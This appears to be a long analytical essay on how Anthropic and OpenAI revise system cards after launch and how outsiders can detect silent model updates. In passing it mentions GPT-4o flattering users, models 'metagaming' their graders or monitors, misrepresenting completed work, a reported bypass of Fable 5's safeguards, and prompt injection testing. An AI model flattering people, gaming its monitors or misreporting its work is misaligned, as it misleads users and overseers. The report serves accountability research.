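The third correction concerns a promise in the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic has a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. For a model that crosses it, Anthropic's policy requires the company to argue that the model is sufficiently well aligned or well monitored. As models approached the threshold, it became harder to judge whether they had crossed it, so Anthropic promised to write such an argument, called a sabotage risk report, for "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities", whether or not they crossed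 the threshold.

Anthropic restated the promise in the Opus 4.6 card as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February 2026 it inserted "frontier" before "models", saying that it did so to accurately mirror the wording in the Opus 4.5 card, which did contain "frontier". Without that context, the edit looks like Anthropic narrowing a safety commitment, since a smaller or cheaper model might outperform Opus 4.5 without counting as a frontier model.

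The corrected sentence still doesn't match the original promise, which covered models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. The corrected version covers any frontier model "exceeding" it. A model slightly better than Opus 4.5 falls under the second wording but arguably not the first. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the correction, so the difference had no effect on that model. Readers can compare the two wordings only because the older card still contains the original promise.

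### A safeguard that changed two days after launch

One of the 32 entries records a change to the system people were using. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure. It worried that such help could speed up other developers who might take fewer precautions.

When Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology classifiers intervened, the Claude apps told the user that an older model was answering. The first version of this safeguard was hidden from users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card's original passage, in which Anthropic described "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. Velosa, a blogger, quotes the card's description of them as "not visible to the user" and cites Anthropic's estimate that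 they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story.

According to Velosa, Anthropic reversed course within a day of the first press report and told WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible. It updated the card on 11 June. Such requests now trigger a switch to an Opus model, and the Claude apps notify the user.

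In the change log, Anthropic states that the safeguard's behaviour changed and lists the sections it edited, but does not reproduce the old description or mention that users could not see the first version at work. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running under the old safeguard, saying it was no longer relevant. In a section on the model's welfare (page 250), Anthropic still explains that the initial version modified Claude's capabilities while it was running, and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures resembling distress. A researcher who got poor answers from Fable 5 on 10 June would learn more about the likely cause from Willison's blog than from the current card.

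Strictly speaking, this was a change to a safeguard around the model. None of the 32 entries records a change to a model's weights.

Anthropic did not make similar revisions when events cast doubt on the card's claims. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after the government directive about a reported bypass of the safeguards. On 25 June it corrected the card again, fixing a broken link among other things, but added no entry about the suspension or the bypass. The summary still described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic did put a suspension notice on the launch announcement, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind.

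Some of the card's scores also depend on parts of the system that Anthropic expected to change. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, but in 20.9% of the trials a safety classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic wrote that it would make the classifiers more precise after launch, and that the Claude apps would switch to the most recent Opus model when a classifier intervened. Opus 5 came out on 24 July. Under that rule, a request that triggers a classifier in the apps should now go to Opus 5, so the 84.3% describes a combination of models that the apps no longer use.

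### Old copies at old addresses

Search indexes list two revisions of the Opus 4.6 system card, each at its own web address. The change log ends at 10 February in the earlier revision and at 6 March in the later one. Both covers say "February 2026", and the earlier copy doesn't mention a newer one, so its readers would reasonably take 53.1% as the current score on Humanity's Last Exam. The earlier copy's address may no longer work, but anyone who saved the file has the same problem.

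Anthropic also gives cards general addresses, which contain the model's name and can lead to the newest file. Its developer documentation uses them for several cards, but links to the Claude 4 card through the fixed address of one PDF. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record on a site that tracks changes to company documents, shows that the file at one general address changed. The site saved one PDF from that address on 8 July 2026 and a different one on 14 July, which included a change log entry from 10 July. The launch copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is also available at a fixed address and has no change log. A person with only that copy can't tell whether Anthropic later corrected the card.

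It is hard for outsiders to compare revisions. ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences between its two Sonnet 5 files, but attributed many of the changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. On another page, it states that it cannot compare the two PDFs' text at all. More usefully, it publishes a content hash for each file, so people can check whether their copy matches either one.

Readers of the card may also learn of a correction later than journalists do. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) includes a 1 July note that Anthropic had sent a corrected BrowseComp result. The BrowseComp entry in the card's change log came nine days later. It may not be the same correction, because it includes instructions for reproducing the result.

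Even Anthropic links to particular revisions. The Fable 5 card links to the Mythos Preview card at two fixed addresses, three pages apart. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* (2026), an article by a software vendor, uses a third. If one of these leads to the first version, its readers will still find the quotation that Opus 4.6 wrote. The only address printed on the cards' covers is Anthropic's home page, which doesn't help readers find a newer copy. Printing the card's general address instead would let the reader of any old copy check for corrections.

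### Whether to leave the launch text alone

A good reason to keep a card largely as it was at launch is that it is evidence about the decision to release the model. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which the company could easily rule out the next level of danger in AI research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. If Anthropic later replaced this passage with better evidence, outsiders could no longer judge whether the release was reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

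But people also use the card to find out what a model is like now. In February 2026, OpenAI advised against relying on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose results appear in the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic's next entry in the list of corrections, on 6 March, adjusted the BrowseComp score by a quarter of a percentage point but didn't mention OpenAI's criticism. Anthropic may have disagreed with the criticism, since it reported SWE-bench Verified scores again for Fable 5 in June. A customer reading the Opus 4.6 card would still not know that the benchmark was disputed.

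Anthropic tends to put new knowledge about risk into new documents. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, it cites "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and refers readers to its August risk report. Its web pages are easier to keep current. Anthropic (2026) recorded in a change log on the Sonnet 5 launch post that an introductory price had become permanent. The model report on Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub, dated 2 October, links to the card for the newly released Sonnet 5.5. Updating these pages does not add a warning to an older card that someone has already opened.

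Anthropic has already used a method that would serve both kinds of reader. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that the sabotage risk report would follow shortly after launch. When the report came out, Anthropic kept that sentence and added a dated note with a link. A similar note beside the old description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have told readers what replaced it, without erasing what Anthropic had released.

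## OpenAI's system cards: from launch documents to an updated website

Anthropic leaves a system card largely as it was at launch and lists corrections at the front. OpenAI also began with launch documents, but since 2025, when a model changes, it has tended to publish a page of test results or an addendum, or to insert a dated paragraph into a card on its website. This gives readers more recent safety scores, but they have to piece together one model's record from several documents whose scores often can't be compared with each other.

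### Launch cards and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a PDF from February 2025, is one of these launch documents. To check whether the model produces disallowed content, OpenAI gave it sets of prompts and had an automated grader score its answers on two measures. One, called not_unsafe, is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's content policy. The other is how often the model avoids refusing harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program.

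Two months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. In *Safety evaluations hub*, a set of seminar slides from Seoul National University, Lee (이, 2025) mentions reports that it praised people even when they described killing animals. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on X on 28 April and in a blog post on 2 May, and it withdrew the update.

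GPT-4o's launch card didn't help people understand this episode because it described an earlier version of the model. The explanations Lee cites came after users had noticed the problem.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, twelve days after the blog post, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page where visitors could select a safety test and compare several models' scores. The tests covered disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and the instruction hierarchy, which is the order in which a model should prioritize conflicting instructions from OpenAI, software developers and users.

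OpenAI created the hub because system cards describe safety at launch, whereas a web page could carry results "on an ongoing basis". It promised periodic updates but set no interval. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported that OpenAI meant to update the hub with "major model updates". OpenAI would decide which updates were major, and a change like the one in April, which kept the model's name, might not have counted.

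None of the four tests measured flattery either, so the scores could all have looked normal if OpenAI had added the April version of GPT-4o to the hub on the day of its release. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT's new models in August 2026 also has no section on flattery, although it includes a test of emotional reliance on the model.

Journalists had other reservations. Lee quotes a Korean business newspaper as saying the hub was really meant to answer controversies, including complaints that OpenAI had rushed some safety tests and published no technical report for other models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. OpenAI said the results covered a subset of its tests and told readers to consult the system cards as well.

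OpenAI revised the hub at least once. At launch, the hub listed a standard and a harder set of tests for disallowed content, and OpenAI measured hallucinations with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a personal tutorial, describes a later version that included an additional set called Production Benchmarks and a variant called SimpleQA-verified. Hallucination scores from before and after that change may therefore come from different questions.

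It is harder to establish how often OpenAI updated the hub, because the page gave only the date of its latest update. OpenAI's promise covered adding new results but not keeping old ones, so a reader who wanted to know what the hub had shown for a model six months earlier might have needed a saved copy.

### Addenda to the GPT-5 card

OpenAI documented a change to GPT-5 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's answers to people in distress, and reported that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65–80%.

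The addendum's tables label the two versions `gpt-5-aug-15` and `gpt-5-oct-3`, so readers can tell which scores belong to which version. They also include slightly worse results on SimpleQA, where accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users no comparable before-and-after table when it acknowledged the flattery problem in April, at least not in the hub that followed.

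Later addenda covered new models. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI published new baseline scores but referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which it described as largely the same. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and referred readers to both earlier documents.

Referring readers to earlier system cards saves OpenAI from repeating text that could also go out of date, but "largely the same" leaves readers to work out what differs. Comparisons can also take some effort to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse on one safety test than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. It cited the GPT-5.1 addendum for the October score, but now labeled that version slightly differently, as `gpt-5-instant-oct3`. OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.2 Instant's errors to faults in the grader and the rest to a real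 decline in some cases, so even a reader who found both scores could not tell how much of the difference was real.

### A website of cards

By 2026, OpenAI was publishing its cards on a dedicated website, *Deployment safety*, which lists the latest documents on its front page. OpenAI says the site is partly meant to show how deployed models perform and what it does to improve them over time. A card can be a web page as well as a PDF, and OpenAI can add to the web page after launch.

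OpenAI added a sentence to the introduction of the GPT-5.5 card, for example, stating that it had updated the card on 24 April 2026 with information about safeguards for the API. It made the update because people could use the model in a new way, not because it had released a new version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, the largest of which is Sol. It includes test results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a tool's output, to make the model disobey its user. At launch, Sol scored 1.000 against a set of known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services, and 0.910 against stronger attacks aimed at its search and function-calling abilities.

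OpenAI later added a passage below these scores that begins "Added August 3, 2026". It describes tests with GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to discover new attacks, and includes a table of results. The added tests address a harder question about the same models, because a perfect score against known attacks is little evidence that a model will resist new ones. OpenAI left the original scores in place, so readers can see both what it reported at launch and what it added 25 days later.

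The page has a change log near the title, but the note beside the passage is more useful to someone who arrives there from a search or a link. Changing the card's date as well would help further. The web page still has "Published July 9, 2026" at the top, and OpenAI's PDF of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which predates the addition, has the same date, so a citation of "the GPT-5.6 card of 9 July" could refer to either text.

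Another note in the card is dated 27 June, twelve days before the stated publication date. In it, OpenAI says it updated some charts on "metagaming" (a model reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it) so that they combine their data consistently. An earlier edition of the card, or at least of that section, must have existed, and the publication date evidently belongs to a later one. The note doesn't identify the charts or give the old values, so it is less informative than Anthropic's entries for its corrected BrowseComp scores.

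### Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant

GPT-5.5 Instant handled everyday ChatGPT conversations from May to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, describes the launch version. OpenAI then updated the model twice under the same name. Its API changelog has entries for 28 May and 24 June that fit the two updates, and its August card links to ChatGPT's release notes for 24 June. Both updates therefore appear to have had dated public notices, but a reader of the May card would have had to look elsewhere to find them.

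OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card about the models introduced on 6 August to replace GPT-5.5 Instant, lists the safety scores for all three versions together. The table below compares these scores with those in the May card. Each figure is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy, so higher is better.

| Category | Launch version, May card | Launch version, August card | May update, August card | June update, August card |
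|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.810 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |

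OpenAI built the tests around difficult conversations that its models were handling badly, and ran them without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

The three August columns show that the model improved after launch. OpenAI had reported in May that the launch version did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on gore and sexual content. The May update raised these scores sharply. The June update raised the gore score again, but the scores for the two categories of sexual content fell slightly. Anyone who relied on the May card in July would have thought the model much weaker in these areas than it was.

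The columns for the launch version are more troubling, because they give different scores for what appears to be the same model. OpenAI warns that values "may vary slightly" from those it published at launch, but the score for hate rose from 0.827 to 1.000, which is more than a slight change. Comparing the May card with the June update suggests that the model got better at avoiding hateful content, from 0.827 to 0.965, while the August card alone shows a small decline, from 1.000 to 0.965.

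The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the tests or the grader. Both cards also include GPT-5.3 Instant, and in all seven categories where the score for GPT-5.5 Instant's launch version changed, GPT-5.3 Instant's score moved in the same direction. On a separate test with images related to self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 0.993 to 0.871 and GPT-5.5 Instant from 0.982 to 0.868. It would be odd for two models to get worse by almost the same amount independently. OpenAI doesn't explain these differences.

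Some of the smaller changes in scores may mean very little. Every extremism score in the disallowed-content tables of the May, July and August cards equals a whole number of answers out of 53, which suggests that the test has 53 conversations. If so, the difference between 0.943 and 0.925 is a single answer. The tables don't give the number of conversations, and Reuel and Hardy criticised the same omission in the Astra card.

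The August card's tables also omit some of the updates. The prompt injection table includes the May update but not the June one, and the table for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, includes neither. OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 15.6 points on the version of HealthBench for clinicians. The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, including average answer length, are identical to those in the May card, so they appear to describe the launch version, although ChatGPT users had the June update until 6 August. Some of the 15.6-point gain may therefore have come from the May and June updates.

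However, OpenAI added to the old model's record by running new tests on it. In the August card, it introduced tests for users under 18 and applied them to all three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On conversations about eating disorders, the launch version scored 0.637 and the June update 0.635, compared with 0.808 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. These results on how ChatGPT treated teenagers in May 2026 appear only in the card for a later model.

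### One name for two models

GPT-5.6 Sol had been available since July. On 6 August, OpenAI put an updated version in ChatGPT and kept the earlier one in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding product. In the card, OpenAI calls the two versions "GPT-5.6 Sol (July)" and "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" and states that the new one does not replace the old. The July and August cards were therefore both current, each for a different version of Sol.

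For its judgements about severe risks, OpenAI tested some things again and relied on the July version for others.

| Subject | Evidence about the August version of Sol |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content, mental health, medical answers, factual errors | New tests |
| Help with laboratory biology | New tests |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | No new test; OpenAI cites the July version's score of 0.529, below the threshold of 0.600 |
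| Cybersecurity | New tests of a near-final version, but no new result on the main test for the Critical threshold |
| Automating AI research | No new tests; OpenAI cites similar general capabilities |
| Acting beyond what the user intended | Tests of the July version, in the July card |

OpenAI gives sensible reasons for some of these choices. For example, a model reaches the indicative level for Critical in biology only if it passes at least two of three tests. The August version had already failed two, so the virus-shell test could not have changed the outcome. Where OpenAI tested both versions, the results were close. On a test of designing DNA sequences, the July version succeeded 13.7% of the time and the August version 12.55%, both far below the 90% threshold.

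The claim that the August version is below Critical in cybersecurity has weaker support. In July, OpenAI used a test called VulnLMP, in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used software and did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI lists VulnLMP in the August card as its test for the Critical threshold but does not report a new run. It concludes that the updated models are below Critical because their measured capabilities resemble those of the July versions. It ran its other tests on a near-final version and writes that it did no further training aimed at cyber skills before release. That makes a large increase in capability unlikely, but the claim still depends on a test of the July version.

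The July card also includes capability tests by outside groups, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The capability sections of the August card contain only OpenAI's own tests, so a customer who wants independent evidence about the version in ChatGPT has to rely on the July findings about the version in Codex.

The scores in the two cards are not directly comparable. The July version of Sol scored 0.708 on gore and 0.948 on sexual content, and the August version scored 0.765 and 0.914. OpenAI measured the August version at its lowest reasoning setting, to match most ChatGPT use, and compared it with the Instant models. In July, it compared Sol with earlier "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The August table of disallowed content leaves out the July version, so it doesn't show which version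 is stricter about gore.

### Why OpenAI warns against comparing cards

OpenAI says that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest results, because its policies, graders, datasets and methods change. In the May card, for example, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one test. It also switched to a new implementation of HealthBench and recalculated the scores of earlier models. In the July card, it introduced a harder set of hacking puzzles because models were solving nearly all of the old ones. It also dropped a test of AI research skills after finding that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

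OpenAI is right to replace tests that are too easy or faulty, as it was right to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It also often runs old models on the new test, which is the best way to compare models fairly. The drawback is that the May card still gives 0.703 for gore, with no note beside the figure that OpenAI now publishes 0.604 for the same version.

Changing methods can also prevent anyone from checking a prediction. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI estimated how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. It took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automated grader to look for violations. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers.

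These forecasts are unusually useful because OpenAI can compare them with what happens after release. It had made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, and by July it had real data on that model, but it had since changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Instead, OpenAI tested the new method by simulating GPT-5.5 again and comparing the result with real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as misrepresenting completed work. These results are evidence about the new method, but the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card remain unchecked. OpenAI has promised to prioritise such checks in future cards.

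The August card has another result that needs a follow-up. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new version of Sol scored 0.901, significantly below the June update's 0.967. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. It made almost the same promise about GPT-5.5 Instant in the May card. If OpenAI reports its findings, readers will benefit most from seeing them, or a link to them, next to the original score.

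### The GPT-6 documents

OpenAI has continued this approach with GPT-6. The front page of the Deployment Safety site lists "GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update" and "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update". Judging by the titles, GPT-6 Luna has a system card, an update shared with Sol, and an addendum of its own. The exact date in the last title improves on labels such as "August", which would be ambiguous if OpenAI updated a model twice in a month.

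Another entry, "Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card: GPT-6.1 Terra", covers a model with a different name, so a person looking for Terra's safety tests has to know that they are filed under Astra. OpenAI thus uses similar titles for a new version of the same model and for a different model.

This system is better than a launch card that never changes for someone who wants to know about the model in ChatGPT today. OpenAI disclosed on the day of release that the August version of Sol did worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content. Publishing separate documents also preserves OpenAI's earlier claims.

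It works less well for people who need the history of one model, such as a researcher studying whether an update caused harm or a company that tested its product on the launch version. For GPT-5.5 Instant, they need the May card for OpenAI's original claims, the changelog and release notes for the update dates, and the August card for the updates' scores. They also have to notice that the two cards score the launch version differently. The August card's title doesn't suggest that it covers GPT-5.5 Instant.

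OpenAI could spare readers most of this work with one page per model that lists each version, its dates of use and the documents that describe it. The hub already let visitors compare several models on the same test, and the same layout would suit several versions of one model. A reader who looked up GPT-5.5 Instant's gore score would then find the original 0.703, the later 0.604 and the two updates' scores together, with the date of each test.

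## Can a reader tell which version of a model a safety claim describes?

To rely on a safety score in a system card, a reader has to know whether the model answering their requests is the one the developer tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way to check this at nine AI companies and found none.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The nine companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, all of which offer their own models through an API. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run models from several developers.

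They wrote 29 questions for the developers and four more for the hosts, and set the scoring rules before they started. The questions cover version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, links between safety tests and versions, repeatable outputs, and outside monitoring. One rater answered them using only documentation, terms of service and ordinary API responses, all of which an outsider could find. The rater recorded a source, a date and a quotation for each score, and used archived copies where a company had changed its documentation. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where no company met a criterion, the researchers searched again for counterexamples.

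The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative:

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
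| A public list of which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot available through the API | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to check that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| The name of the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

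Only Anthropic partly identifies the version its claims describe. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that not every number in the card describes the released model.

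A company's total score is a poor guide to how well it links its claims to model versions. Questions about retiring old models are worth up to 12 of the 37 points, and those about linking safety tests to versions are worth 7. OpenAI came first even though the safety card that the researchers examined didn't name a fixed snapshot.

The study has other limits. A second person checked the evidence but didn't score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine companies use changelogs to document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, but the code beside that sentence gives three. Either figure supports their conclusion that companies announce new models more reliably than changes to existing ones.

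A low score also means only that the researchers found little public evidence. A company could keep careful internal records of every change and still score low, but those records wouldn't help customers or outside researchers, who can't see them.

### Following one score from the GPT-5 card

OpenAI documented GPT-5 more thoroughly than most models, so Abraham and Bucknall use it to show where the connection between a safety claim and a model version fails. Suppose an auditor wants to check one of the disallowed-content scores in the GPT-5 system card.

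The auditor starts with the name of the tested model. In its system card, OpenAI reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. According to the researchers, these names refer to product lines whose underlying models change over time.

Next, the auditor looks for the same model in the API, where one of the identifiers is `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a dated snapshot. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced the scores, so the auditor can't tell whether this is the right one. The later addendum doesn't resolve this, because OpenAI labels ChatGPT's August model there as `gpt-5-aug-15`, which has a different date from the API snapshot.

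If OpenAI added the exact identifier to the card, the auditor could request that snapshot and would see a model name in the API's response. But OpenAI supplies that name itself, and the public has no way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match the ones used in the safety tests.

The auditor also can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the tested snapshot, because the policies cover the company's whole service.

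For most readers, the bigger problem is that OpenAI's card doesn't identify which snapshot its scores describe. OpenAI could easily fix this by printing an identifier beside each set of scores. Customers would still have to trust that OpenAI serves the snapshot it names, but that is a much smaller assumption than a guess about which snapshot the card describes. Being unable to verify which snapshot OpenAI serves matters most to a regulator or researcher who has reason to doubt the company. An identifier on the card wouldn't help people who use ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't disclose which dated snapshot they are using.

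### One name, several systems

DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it has changed about every two months on average. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' software would continue to work. A company that uses the alias gets the newest model without editing its code. But a company that tested `deepseek-chat` for safety in the summer of 2024 and kept using it was soon running a model it hadn't tested.

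DeepSeek announced these releases, and Google tells customers that its automatically updated aliases point to the latest stable Gemini model. The problem is worse when a provider redirects a name without announcing it, because customers have no reason to repeat their tests.

A name can also refer to different systems on different hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies its own content filter to GPT-5, a filter that OpenAI's API doesn't use. The filter may well make the model safer, but OpenAI's scores describe the model without it. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed, lower-precision format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model it serves.

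Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it as available until 10 September. For 143 days, a reader of Anthropic's documentation could have thought that Claude 3 Haiku was no longer in use.

### What a content hash can show

Abraham and Bucknall found a much stronger identifier at Replicate, one of the seven hosts. Replicate identifies each deployed model by a content hash, which changes if any part of the file changes. It also keeps older versions available, so a researcher can record the hash of a tested model and request the same version later.

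The researchers write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is identical, bit for bit, to the tested one. This slightly overstates what a remote customer can verify, because the customer sends a request containing the hash and gets an answer back, but never sees the file on Replicate's servers. The hash prevents a host from quietly redirecting an old name to a new file, since the new file would need a new name, but a dishonest host could still run something else. An auditor with access to the servers could check by calculating the hash there.

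A hash also covers only the files it was computed from. If the system prompt and classifiers are stored elsewhere, the host can change them without changing the hash. For example, when Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard with a visible one, some users were getting very different answers, but a hash of the weights alone would presumably have stayed the same.

Developers could publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and each classifier without revealing their contents. Readers of a system card could then see which part had changed since the tests, though they would still need the developer to explain what the change did.

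Replicate gets no extra credit on the scorecard for its hashes, because one of the questions for hosts accepts either a content hash or another fixed identifier. Replicate received three points out of four, the same as five other hosts.

Some methods can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but they take a lot of computation or require the provider's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one cryptographic method, zkLLM, that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Another method, TOPLOC, takes less computation but still depends on the provider's cooperation.

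### Detecting changes from outside

Without a provider's help, outsiders can send a model the same requests over time and look for changes in its answers. The main difficulty is that answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Models choose words partly at random, and even without that randomness, small differences in hardware and server load can affect the result. Cost is another problem. A project called DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

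Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper approach. They sent each model the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word). Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, and the researchers compared the averages of these probabilities over time. They checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months.

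The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Any host can download those weights and alter how it runs the model, so public weights don't guarantee stable behavior. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including one serving `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` that they watched from June to December 2025. They did find a change in GPT-4o on Azure during the same period.

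Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 changes were real. When the researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the reply. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, return token probabilities. The test uses inputs for which a model assigns almost equal probability to two tokens. With the randomness setting at its lowest, a model should always give its most likely token, but on these inputs its output varies between the two. A very small change to the model can break the tie, after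 which it always gives the same token.

The researchers find such inputs by sending many short, random ones three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. They collect 50 replies to each remaining input as a reference and compare new replies with them. The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets.

The error rates for this simple form of the test depend on the number of replies. If each of two tokens comes up half the time, the chance that three new replies are all the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, and the test would then report a change that hadn't happened. With ten new replies, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The test is very unlikely to miss a real change. If the model now always returns one of the tokens, the test misses this only if all 50 reference replies were also that token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰.

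To save money, the researchers used only three new replies per input, but they averaged the results over five inputs. On nine small models that they had deliberately altered, the test reached a ROC AUC of 0.9, which means it gives a changed model a more suspicious score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. This figure isn't an error rate, because the number of false alarms depends on how suspicious a score must be before the user treats it as a change.

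The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who chose a name with an exact version number could therefore have been moved to an entirely different model, with only the changelog to explain it.

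*KBF* (2026) gives plainer error counts for a different kind of test, which compares a model's answers to probe questions with its earlier answers. The test gave no false alarms in 16 retests of unchanged models, and then none in another 28. That is encouraging, but 44 retests are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent. The researchers also checked whether the test could detect one model replacing another, using every pairing of 16 models, and it missed 13 pairs.

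All 13 were upgrades to a better model. Missing an upgrade matters a good deal for a safety claim, because the better model may be able to do dangerous things that the tested one couldn't. It may not matter much to a customer who only wants to know whether a host is cheating them with a cheaper model.

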